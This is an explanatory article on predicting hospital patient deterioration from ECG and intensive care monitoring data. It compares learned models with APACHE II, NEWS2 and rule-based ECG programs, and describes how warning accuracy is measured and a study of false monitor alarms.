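# Predicting patient deterioration from ECG and intensive care monitoring data: machine learning compared with earlier medical scoring

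## What bedside monitors record and how a warning is judged

Patient deterioration is a serious worsening in a hospital patient's condition: cardiac arrest, shock, respiratory failure, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death. Hospitals have long watched for it with bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a fixed limit, and with point scores, which nurses can add up from a few measurements without a computer. More recently, researchers and companies have built learned models, which are prediction formulas whose weights come from the records of past patients. Some are plain logistic regressions, which weight each measurement and turn the sum into a probability. Others are deep neural networks that take in the raw heart tracing. All of these tools turn measurements into a warning, and the same few measures of accuracy apply to them.

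### The signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A diagnostic ECG lasts ten seconds and records 12 leads, or electrical views of the heart. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (2023), a public collection of about 800,000 diagnostic ECGs, stores 500 values a second for each lead, or 60,000 per ECG. A bedside monitor usually records fewer leads but runs continuously while the patient is connected. Clinicians first used ECG monitoring to follow heart rate and rhythm. The American Heart Association's *Update to Practice Standards for Electrocardiographic Monitoring in Hospital Settings* (2017) adds other uses, including monitoring for ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

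Intensive care monitors usually record other signals besides the ECG. A catheter in an artery gives a continuous blood pressure reading. A fingertip sensor shines light through the skin to track the pulse, and the monitor uses that signal to calculate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. The ECG electrodes often measure breathing too, because the electrical resistance of the chest changes as the lungs fill.

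Bedside monitors record data at two levels of detail. A waveform is the full signal, sampled many times a second. A numeric is a single figure, such as a heart rate of 82, which the monitor usually computes from a waveform. *MIMIC-III Waveform Database* (Moody, Moody and colleagues, 2020) contains recordings from about 30,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, with waveforms sampled 125 times a second and numerics recorded once a second or once a minute. A steady rhythm and an irregular one can both average 82 beats a minute, and only the waveform preserves the difference.

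Hospitals rarely keep waveforms. Monitors analyse the signals live, and the central station discards them after a set number of days (Moody, Hao and colleagues, 2022, *MIMIC-IV Waveform Database*). A hospital that wants to train a model on waveforms has to start archiving them first, and the recordings will be messy. One 22-day recording from a newborn in the earlier Boston collection consists of 427 segments and gaps. Staff sometimes forget to reset a monitor when a patient leaves, so one file can contain data from two people. The export system also thinned out the ECG samples, leaving them unevenly spaced, which makes the signal unsuitable for some kinds of automatic analysis even though it looks fine to the eye.

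An ordinary ward may not record any continuous signal. Nurses take vital signs as spot checks, typically every four to eight hours according to *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards*, and type them into the chart. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on surgical patients in which four-hourly checks missed half of the episodes of low blood pressure lasting 15 minutes or more, and over 90% of the episodes in which oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour.

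Laboratory results are sparser still, and they arrive only when a clinician has ordered the test. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a learned model with 97 inputs for ward patients, which reuses the last recorded value when a current one is missing. The developers let lactate and blood gas values stand for only 24 hours, because staff tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse. A recent lactate result therefore suggests that a doctor already suspected deterioration, and a model that uses it may be picking up that suspicion as much as the patient's physiology.

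### Which events count, and how early

Studies differ in which events they count as deterioration. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, counted death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. Of 362,926 hospital stays in a Connecticut health system, 4.6% included such a death or transfer. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, studying heart patients, also count cardiac arrest, emergency surgery and emergency intubation (putting a breathing tube into the windpipe).

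Each of these events is an imperfect measure of deterioration. *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process* explains the problems with each. Transfer to intensive care depends on free beds, the patient's wishes about treatment, the opinion of the staff on duty, and the local early warning score, which is a problem if that score is being tested. Cardiac arrest and death are unambiguous, but they come late, and arrests are so rare that even large datasets contain few. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 articles on such scores and found that developers most often chose to predict death.

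The argument for early warning is that delayed care may harm patients. *Emergency critical care*, a review of the gap between falling critically ill and reaching intensive care, cites a study in which each extra hour of delay was associated with a 3% rise in the adjusted odds of death, though patients who waited longer may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Patients often show warning signs before they deteriorate severely. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* cites a finding that 59.4% of patients had at least one abnormal vital sign up to four hours before their heart or breathing stopped. Nobody knows how much notice is enough. Edelson and colleagues point to data suggesting that transfer within four to six hours of the first signs may help, and say that the ideal lead time probably depends on what the patient needs.

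Detecting an event is a different task from forecasting one. The monitors in Khanna and colleagues' study alerted nurses to abnormalities that were already present: oxygen saturation below 90%, mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg, or heart rate above 110 beats per minute. A forecast counts as right only if the event occurs later, within a set period called the prediction horizon. Forecasting relies on early signs, such as the subtle changes in heart and breathing patterns that Keim-Malpass and colleagues report up to 24 hours before a patient is obviously ill.

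In practice, it can be hard to separate predicting deterioration from recognising it. If a patient in shock is already waiting three hours for an intensive care bed, an alert during the wait counts as predicting a transfer within 24 hours, even though staff already know the patient needs one. Measuring lead time, the interval between the first alert and the event, partly guards against this. When Edelson and colleagues compared six scores at a high-risk threshold, median lead times ranged from zero to 11 hours.

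### Measuring accuracy

Most of these systems produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of events that the system flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without an event for whom it raises no alert. Staff who respond to the alerts care more about positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are followed by the event, which depends heavily on how common the event is.

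If 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate in the next day, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 16 of them and miss 4. It will also flag 98 of the 980 who will not deteriorate. Staff will get 114 alerts, 16 of them correct, so the positive predictive value is 14%, or about one correct alert in seven.

Now move the same system to a ward where only 2 patients in 1,000 will deteriorate. On average it flags 1.6 of them, along with 99.8 of the 998 who will be fine. About one alert in 63 is right. The system has not become any worse at telling patients apart, and the number of false alerts has hardly changed. There are simply fewer true ones among them. In general:

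positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients who will have the event.

The figure of 20 in 1,000 is realistic. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, put the rate of deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 per patient per day. At that rate small changes in specificity matter a great deal. With sensitivity at 99%, they calculate, a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% cuts the positive predictive value from about two thirds to one third. The comparison by Edelson and colleagues has a real case of the same effect. At a medium-risk threshold eCARTv5 had a specificity of 97.2%, and the National Early Warning Score, a point score, had 94.5%. Their sensitivities were nearly equal, at about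 52%. But 17.3% of the learned model's alerts were right, against 9.5% for the point score. (Edelson and Churpek also helped to develop eCART.)

Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a positive predictive value under 50%, too low for most diagnostic tests, can be acceptable for deterioration warnings, because a false alert leads only to a brief bedside check, while a missed event may lead to a death. How low the value can go depends on how many checks staff can do before alarm fatigue makes them respond slowly or not at all.

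Published studies usually lead with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead because it averages over thresholds that no hospital would use and does not account for how rare the event is. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with two made-up scores, Red with an AUROC of 0.93 and Blue with 0.88. At a workable threshold, Red catches 85% of events, but only about 11% of its alerts are right, and it sends staff to 16 patients a day for every 100 on the ward. Blue catches 70% of events, but 30% of its alerts are right and it makes well under half as many calls, so a hospital with few staff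 to spare might reasonably prefer it.

AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten of them should deteriorate. If every predicted risk were doubled, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor would read "20%" for patients whose real risk was about 10%. Calibration matters most where staff see the risk itself and not just an alert.

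Sensitivity also depends on whether researchers count individual scores or whole hospital stays. At the threshold above, eCARTv5 had 52% sensitivity when Edelson and colleagues took each score separately and looked 24 hours ahead. When they took each hospital stay as a whole and credited an alert at any time before the event, eCARTv5 caught 84% of deteriorations at the same threshold. The second figure includes some alerts that came days before the event, and it is doubtful whether warnings that early help.

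### From an accurate warning to a better outcome

The simplest test of a model is retrospective. Developers hold back some old records, run the model on them and compare its predictions with what happened. Records from the same hospital reflect the same equipment, patients and test-ordering habits, so the result tends to overstate how well the model would perform elsewhere. External validation tests the model on patients from a hospital or period not used to build it. Of the 34 articles in Gerry and colleagues' review that developed a score, 23 included this step.

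An outside test can still use unrepresentative patients. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, give the example of models that look for structural heart disease in an ordinary ECG. Checking a model's answer requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and only some patients have had one, generally because a doctor had a reason to order it. Disease is likely to be more common among these patients than among everyone who gets an ECG. If so, by the arithmetic above, the positive predictive value measured in the scanned group will be too high for the wider one. Testing at a second hospital has the same problem if that hospital also scans only patients whose doctors suspect heart disease.

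The next stage of testing is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data in the hospital where it is meant to be used, but nobody treating patients sees its output. This reveals problems that curated archives hide. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists delays, missing inputs and patients unlike those the model was built on. Joshi and colleagues report that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants got worse in a silent trial because the children's ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the data format all differed from the training set. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported AUROC and similar measures, while far fewer checked the model's output against the clinical facts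 on site.

Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, is also the last chance to measure its accuracy before alerts influence treatment. Once staff act on alerts, a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the event, and the warning is then counted as a false alarm (the treatment paradox).

The tests described so far measure whether predictions come true. A patient benefits only if the alert reaches someone who did not already know of the risk, early enough to matter, and that person changes the patient's care in a way that works. A model could reach an AUROC of 0.95 largely by identifying patients whom every nurse on the ward is already watching. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that putting a model into use is itself an intervention, and that developers should estimate its effect on patients as they would for any other change in care. *Clinician perspectives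 and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* notes that early warning scores often fail to show better patient outcomes once hospitals deploy them.

A before-and-after study is the easier way to look for such an effect. For example, *Impact of wearable wireless continuous vital sign monitoring in abdominal surgical patients* compares patients from a time when nurses scored them once a day with later patients who also wore a chest patch that sent heart and breathing rates every five minutes. The weakness of this design is that other things also change over time, so the effects of new staff, a new surgical technique or healthier patients would look like effects of the patch.

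A randomized trial deals with this by deciding by chance which patients' warnings staff will see. Trials of alerts often randomize rooms or whole wards, because responding to alerts for one patient is likely to change how a nurse cares for others. In a year-long trial by Khanna and colleagues, two surgical wards switched between visible and hidden monitoring about every four weeks. All patients wore a wrist monitor, but during hidden monitoring the team concealed the readings and switched off all but the most extreme alerts. The monitors detected abnormal values and did not forecast them, but the results still show that an improvement in a vital sign can occur without a clear improvement in outcomes. Among the 798 patients analysed, the median time with oxygen saturation below 90% in the first 48 hours was 71 minutes with visible monitoring and 104 minutes with hidden monitoring. Visible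 monitoring did not significantly reduce low blood pressure or fast heart rate. Four patients died in the visible monitoring group and seven in the hidden monitoring group, while 21 and 31, respectively, went to intensive care. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to establish whether visible monitoring affected these outcomes. For intensive care transfers, the data were compatible with anything from a 59% reduction to a 17% increase.

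## Point scores and rules: APACHE II, the National Early Warning Score and rule-based ECG reading

Hospitals scored patients by hand for decades before machine learning models arrived. Two scores still widely used are APACHE II, which estimates the risk that an intensive care patient will die in hospital, and the National Early Warning Score, which nurses on ordinary wards use to decide when to call for help. For both scores, clinicians set the points for each measurement mainly by judgement, using data as support.

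### APACHE II

Intensive care units treat people with very different illnesses, and in the 1970s doctors had no precise way to describe their unit's patients to doctors in another. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) was meant to provide one. Wagner and Draper (1984), two of its developers, date the start of the work to 1978 in *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement*. A group of experienced intensive care clinicians chose the 34 measurements used in the first version and agreed how many points to give each abnormal value. If staff had not measured something, it counted as normal, on the assumption that they would have checked anything likely to be badly wrong.

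The first version of APACHE used 34 measurements. Its creator, William Knaus, recalls in an interview for MDCalc's *APACHE II Score* that the team would start its calculations on a Friday evening and wait until Monday morning for the computer to finish. For the second version, they cut the list to 12 so that the whole score fitted on one side of a sheet of paper. Knaus thinks this was the most important improvement. A research associate later saw APACHE II taped to the wall of a hospital in Kuala Lumpur that had no mattresses.

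The developers again used judgement to choose the 12 measurements, favouring objective ones that hospitals took often and that covered the main organ systems. They changed the original points only slightly. *APACHE II* (Knaus, Draper and colleagues, 1985) reported results for 5,815 admissions to intensive care at 13 American hospitals. Scores could range from 0 to 71.

To calculate the score, staff take the worst value of each measurement from the first 24 hours in intensive care. A normal value scores 0, and an abnormal one scores up to 4 points depending on how far it is from normal. For the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15, staff add 15 minus the rating. Age adds up to 6 points, and severe chronic disease adds 2 or 5. The table applies this to an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman with respiratory failure from pneumonia and no chronic disease.

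| Input | Range that earns 0 points | Worst value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 36–38.4 | 39.2 | 3 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | 70–109 | 65 | 2 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 70–109 | 125 | 2 |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 12–24 | 32 | 1 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mm Hg) | over 70 | 58 | 3 |
| Arterial pH | 7.33–7.49 | 7.30 | 2 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 130–149 | 138 | 0 |
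| Potassium (mmol/L) | 3.5–5.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.6–1.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Haematocrit (%) | 30–45.9 | 28 | 2 |
| White cells (thousands per mm³) | 3–14.9 | 18 | 1 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Age | 44 or under | 68 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **22** |

A score of 22 is not yet a risk. For that, the developers published a logistic equation, which ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator* reproduces:

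ln[R ÷ (1 − R)] = −3.517 + (0.146 × score) + 0.603 if the patient had emergency surgery + a weight for the diagnosis

R is the risk of dying in hospital, and R ÷ (1 − R) is the odds. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.16. The woman had no surgery, and respiratory failure from infection has a diagnosis weight of 0, so the right-hand side is −3.517 + 3.212 = −0.305. The odds are therefore 0.74, and the risk is 0.74 ÷ 1.74, or about 42%. That is close to the original study's 40% death rate for patients scoring 20 to 24, as reported in *Factors Influencing Morbidity and Mortality Rates in Tertiary Intensive Care Units*.

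The diagnosis weight can matter more than the score. Drug overdose has a weight of −3.353, because most of these patients recover once the drug wears off. An overdose patient with the same 22 points has a predicted risk of only 2.5%. The developers left out all 785 heart bypass patients when they derived the equation, because surgery and anaesthesia had raised these patients' scores but only 1.5% of them died.

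APACHE II includes a very small learned model built on a hand-made score. Clinicians chose the points, but the coefficients in the equation came from patient records. The equation ranked the patients in the study well, with an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.851 for the 34-measurement version. But according to ClinCalc, the developers had used those same patients to build the equation.

### A score for comparing groups

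A predicted risk of 42% describes a group of similar patients, not which of them will die. That is enough for comparing hospitals, which is what the developers wanted. The predicted risks of everyone a unit treated in a year add up to the number of deaths to expect given how sick they were, which can be compared with the unit's actual deaths. Crude death rates would mislead because units take such different patients. When Wagner and Draper's group used the original APACHE in a community hospital, the average intensive care patient scored 7 points for acute illness, against 16 at George Washington University's hospital. Most of the community hospital's intensive care patients were there for close observation and did not need aggressive treatment. The 1984 article also proposed adjusting Medicare's payments to hospitals for the severity of their patients' illness, which depends on averages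 too.

APACHE II is poorly suited to warning staff that an individual patient is deteriorating. Staff cannot complete the score until the first day is over, and the original study never recalculated it after that, so a patient who worsened on day four would keep the score from day one. Staff may also disagree about the inputs. *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients* reports that using APACHE II for individuals leads to "frequent misclassification", and lists three elements that need an extra decision or calculation, including the coma rating and the assessment of lung function. Errors of a few points may average out over a thousand patients, but a single error of that size can move a patient across a treatment threshold.

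The equation also goes out of date. Suppose better care halves the odds of death for every patient. The woman with pneumonia now has a real risk of about 27%, but the 1985 equation still puts it at 42%. The AUROC stays the same, but the calibration is badly off. Any ordinary unit would seem excellent, because fewer of its patients would die than the equation predicted. Knaus says that scoring systems don't get better with age, and advises users to keep the score but pair it with outcomes from current patients.

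Refitting a score means keeping its points and estimating new coefficients from recent records. *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, a study of a newer model in Scotland, reports that researchers did this with British data. But the Scottish national audit that supplied the study's data was still using the original American coefficients to calculate predicted deaths.

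The developers released APACHE III in 1991 and APACHE IV in 2006. Both use more measurements than APACHE II, and MSD Manual's *Critical Care Scoring Systems* describes them as more cumbersome and somewhat less used. Knaus had expected computers to collect the inputs automatically by then, but hospital systems could not exchange data well enough. With hindsight, Knaus would have stayed with APACHE II and kept updating its database.

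### The National Early Warning Score

Early warning scores for ordinary wards grew out of studies of the abnormal vital signs that often precede a cardiac arrest or death. Gerry and colleagues trace the first one to 1997. Many more followed, and hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) modified them locally, so the same patient could get different scores in two hospitals, or even on two wards of one hospital. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, launched the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 to replace them all, and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2.

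The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is frank about how the group chose the points. It looked at an analysis of patient data and at the ranges that existing scores used, and settled the rest by discussion. It had to use measurements that staff already took, and it put more weight on getting every hospital to use one score than on finding the best possible one. The college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), gives the bands:

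| Measurement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Breathing air or extra oxygen | | Oxygen | | Air | | | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse per minute | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
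| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | Not alert, or newly confused |
| Temperature (°C) | ≤35 | | 35.1–36 | 36.1–38 | 38.1–39 | ≥39.1 | |

A separate oxygen scale applies to patients whose lungs cannot clear carbon dioxide, usually because of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88% to 92% in these patients. The first version of NEWS lacked this scale, and users worried that it was leading staff to give these patients too much oxygen.

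The total determines how often nurses check the patient and who comes to the bedside:

- At 0, nurses repeat the measurements at least every 12 hours.
- From 1 to 4, they repeat them at least every four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether the patient needs more.
- At 5 or 6, they check at least hourly, and a ward doctor or acute care nurse reviews the patient urgently.
- At 7 or more, monitoring is continuous, and a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment.

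A 3 on any one measurement also calls for hourly checks and an urgent review, whatever the total.

For example, a patient might be breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), with an oxygen saturation of 94% (1) on air (0), a systolic pressure of 105 (1) and a pulse of 112 (2). The patient is alert (0) and has a temperature of 38.4 °C (1). The National Early Warning Score is 7, so the patient needs an emergency response. No single reading scores 3, and a monitor with a separate alarm limit for each one might well not sound. The total is high because several readings are slightly abnormal at once.

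This patient's score also depends heavily on where the bands fall. A pulse of 110 instead of 112 would reduce the total to 6 and the response by one step, but a pulse of 130 would leave the total at 7. APACHE II gives no points for 22 breaths a minute or a temperature of 38.4 °C, which together earn 3 points in NEWS2. The two scores have different purposes, so their bands need not match, but neither set of cut-offs marks a natural boundary between well and ill.

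Before NEWS was launched, members of the group that developed it tested it on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 acute medical admissions to a British hospital. They compared it with 33 other early warning scores at predicting cardiac arrest, death or an unanticipated move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. NEWS performed best and produced the fewest alerts for each event it detected. But the group had drawn on this analysis when setting the points, so the test probably overstated its accuracy somewhat. Later studies in emergency departments and ambulances in several countries found that patients with higher scores tended to have worse outcomes.

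The original NEWS alert rules treated a score of 3 on one measurement as equal to a total of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient records then showed that responding to single 3s as well as to totals of 5 or more would add 40% to the workload and catch only 3% more adverse outcomes. NEWS2 therefore ranks a single 3 below a total of 5.

### Computers that apply written rules

Someone still has to take the measurements for NEWS and, on a paper chart, add up the score. Computers took over both jobs early for the ECG. Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021), in *Automated ECG Interpretation*, trace the first efforts to Washington, D.C., around 1960. In 1961, the doctor and engineer Hubert Pipberger published work on separating normal from abnormal ECGs. By 1980, the company Marquette was selling an ECG machine with a built-in interpretation program, 12SL, according to *Artificial intelligence-based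 ECG analysis*.

*PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* describes three steps used by both 12SL and its main academic rival, from the University of Glasgow. Each program first combines the heartbeats in the recording into one typical beat. It then measures that beat, along with features of the full recording such as heart rate. Finally, it applies rules that turn the measurements into diagnostic statements. One classic rule, which a cardiologist can check with a ruler, is for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. It adds the height of the upward spike (the R wave) in lead V5 or V6 to the depth of the dip after the spike (the S wave) in lead V1. A total above 3.5 millivolts suggests hypertrophy, according to Primary Care Notebook's *Computer-assisted ECG interpretation*.

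Such programs spread widely despite their errors. A 1976 evaluation found them 80% accurate overall and concluded that an experienced physician should check every reading. By 2006 they were reading more than 100 million ECGs a year, according to *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway*. A Japanese task force, in its *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, still judges their accuracy unsatisfactory by expert standards. Unlike an early warning score, the programs identify what is wrong with the heart at the time of the recording and do not forecast what will happen to the patient. They contributed to forecasting mainly in an indirect way. In the mid-1980s Marquette began selling a database for storing ECGs in a standard form, and American hospitals adopted it early and now hold the archives of millions of tracings that researchers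 use to train neural networks.

Other programs applied rules to the whole patient record. HELP has run at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City since 1967. It began in a heart catheterisation laboratory and an intensive care unit for patients recovering from open-heart surgery, then grew into the information system for the whole hospital (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, *The HELP hospital information system*, 1999). By 1983, its developers had spent more than 15 years working on data collection and the medical logic that used the data (Pryor, Gardner and colleagues, *The HELP System*, 1983). Laboratory results reached HELP within seconds of leaving the instruments. The program checked them against its rules and alerted staff to life-threatening findings. HELP had automated data collection, which Knaus was still waiting for decades later, but medical experts still had to write each rule.

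### Do scores and response teams save lives?

Hospitals paired early warning criteria with rapid response teams, called medical emergency teams in Australia, to get skilled help to the bedside in time. An early study, *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* (2003), reported 63 cardiac arrests among 21,090 patients at an Australian hospital in the four months before the team started, and 22 among 20,921 in a four-month period after it started, a fall of about two thirds. But the first period ran from May to August, the southern winter, and the second from November to February, more than a year later. Sicker winter patients or other changes at the hospital could account for part of the difference.

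*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a much stronger test, which randomized 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Over six months, the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The teams may still have had some benefit. Twenty-three hospitals may have been too few to reveal a modest one. Staff also called the team to only a minority of the patients who met the criteria, so the trial tested the teams only at the low rate at which hospitals used them. The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit, because the trial counted an unplanned move to intensive care as a bad result, and a good team will sometimes move a patient there sooner. The trial predates NEWS by seven years and provides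 little evidence on whether a better score would have prompted more calls.

Hospitals adopted rapid response teams anyway. In 2005 the US-based Institute for Healthcare Improvement made the teams one of six measures in a campaign to save 100,000 lives, and a consensus conference that June recommended them. According to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, none of the MERIT hospitals that had introduced a team later gave it up.

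The evidence for the scores themselves is no stronger. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* cites hospital reports of 20% lower mortality from sepsis and acute illness, and 50% fewer cardiac arrests, since manual scores were introduced. Those figures compare different periods, which was also the main weakness of the early team study. The Royal College of Physicians wrote in 2017 that evidence of lives saved was "beginning to emerge", but the same document listed the effect of NEWS on patients' outcomes as a subject for future research. It explained that the effect is hard to establish because researchers cannot tell a bad score from a slow response unless hospitals respond to a given score in the same way. Scores and teams may well save some lives, but the best trial did not show that they do.

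### What fixed points gain and lose

NEWS2 costs almost nothing to use. The Royal College of Physicians lets anyone copy the charts, and a nurse can work out the total by hand. A doctor can see at once which readings produced a score of 7, and a hospital that doubts the score can test it on its own records without a vendor's permission. Everyone who uses it also gets the same score from the same readings, which was the main reason for having a national score.

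NEWS2 is simple, but it ignores age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes, and it produces many false alarms. When Edelson and colleagues compared scores on the same patients, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.831, against 0.895 for the machine learning model eCARTv5.

Each NEWS2 total also reflects only the patient's current measurements. A patient whose score has risen from 2 to 7 since breakfast gets the same total as one whose score has fallen from 11 to 7, though the first is probably in more danger. Nurses can see the trend on the chart, but it doesn't affect the score. The weights ignore the cause of an abnormal reading, so a pulse of 112 adds 2 points whether the patient has a fever, is bleeding internally or has just walked to the bathroom. A total of 7 also doesn't give the probability of any event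 within a stated time, a criticism that *MEWS++* makes of rule-based scores in general. Researchers therefore have to fit a model that converts NEWS2 totals into risks before they can check the score's calibration.

The college advises using a different tool for children under 16 and pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to acute illness. It advises caution with NEWS2 after a spinal cord injury, because the injury itself can disturb pulse, temperature and blood pressure and may make the score unreliable. For all other patients, the college says that a worried nurse or doctor should call for help whatever the score.

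## Monitor alarms and alarm fatigue: one month in five intensive care units

Unlike the National Early Warning Score, a bedside monitor checks each reading separately and continuously, and it sounds an alarm whenever one looks abnormal. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) measured how many alarms this produces. The researchers stored every alarm and the underlying signals from the five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013.

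### What makes a monitor sound

The simplest alarms go off when a vital sign stays outside a set range for a few seconds. In the San Francisco units, the default limits were 50 and 130 beats a minute for heart rate, 90 and 160 mm Hg for arterial pressure, and 90% for oxygen saturation. Nurses could change the limits for an individual patient.

To monitor heart rhythm, a program in the monitor searches the ECG for QRS complexes, the sharp spikes that appear each time the heart's main pumping chambers (the ventricles) contract. It then applies written rules to their timing and shape. Three seconds without a QRS complex count as a pause, and about five or six seconds as asystole, meaning the heart has stopped. A beat that starts in the ventricles rather than higher in the heart usually has a wider complex. Six such beats in a row at 100 a minute or more count as ventricular tachycardia, a fast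 rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping enough blood.

Monitors also raise technical alarms, for example when an electrode comes loose. When the ECG signal is noisy, the monitor first shows a silent message. If the noise continues, the monitor stops checking the rhythm and sounds a continuous foghorn tone.

Hospitals can choose how urgent many of these alarms sound. At the San Francisco hospital, the most serious ones gave three beeps that repeated until someone silenced them. Others gave one or two beeps, and the least serious appeared only as text.

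### 187 audible alarms per bed per day

The study included all 461 patients treated in the five units that month. Their monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 were audible. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms of six rhythm types that the hospital considered important enough to be audible. For each alarm, they looked at seven ECG leads and, where available, the arterial pressure and pulse signals. For example, an asystole alarm was false if the arterial pressure kept pulsing. Pairs of reviewers judged a random sample of 300 alarms and agreed on 95% of them. Of all 12,671 alarms, 88.8% were false.

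| Alarm | What triggers it | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Coarse waves with no distinct beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least 6 ventricular beats in a row, at 100 a minute or more | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least 6 ventricular beats, at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
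| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | At least 3 ventricular beats in a row, at 50 a minute or less | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient generated 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%, so the overall figure depends heavily on that person. But even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms needed no action either. One patient had an implanted device that quickly ended each episode of ventricular tachycardia. Among the other patients, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, of which only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so delaying the alarm by 30 seconds would be dangerous. A 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept those the hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology wanted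 to know about.

The researchers did not search for events that the monitors had missed, but they reported that multiple alarms preceded all 17 of the month's cardiac and respiratory arrests.

### Where the false alarms came from

The patient with 5,725 alarms had very small QRS complexes in the limb leads. The monitor missed many beats and repeatedly sounded alarms for a slow or stopped heart, although the chest lead showed the beats clearly. The same thing happened with other patients. Reviewers could see a QRS complex in at least one lead in 91% of false asystole alarms and 94% of false pause alarms. An American standard lets monitors count QRS complexes as small as 0.15 millivolts, but manufacturers often set a higher minimum and may require it in more than one lead.

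Wide QRS complexes caused another group of false alarms. Bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring, widens the QRS complex of every beat, and a pacemaker can have the same effect. The monitor may then misclassify ordinary beats as a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The monitors had a setting for pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients who needed it.

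Movement can also look like an arrhythmia on an ECG. In one example, six leads seemed to show ventricular tachycardia while the seventh showed a normal rhythm, probably because the patient was brushing their teeth. The bedside screen normally displayed two leads, and the seventh was not one of them. Only 9% of false alarms occurred with a persistently poor ECG signal, fewer than the researchers had expected.

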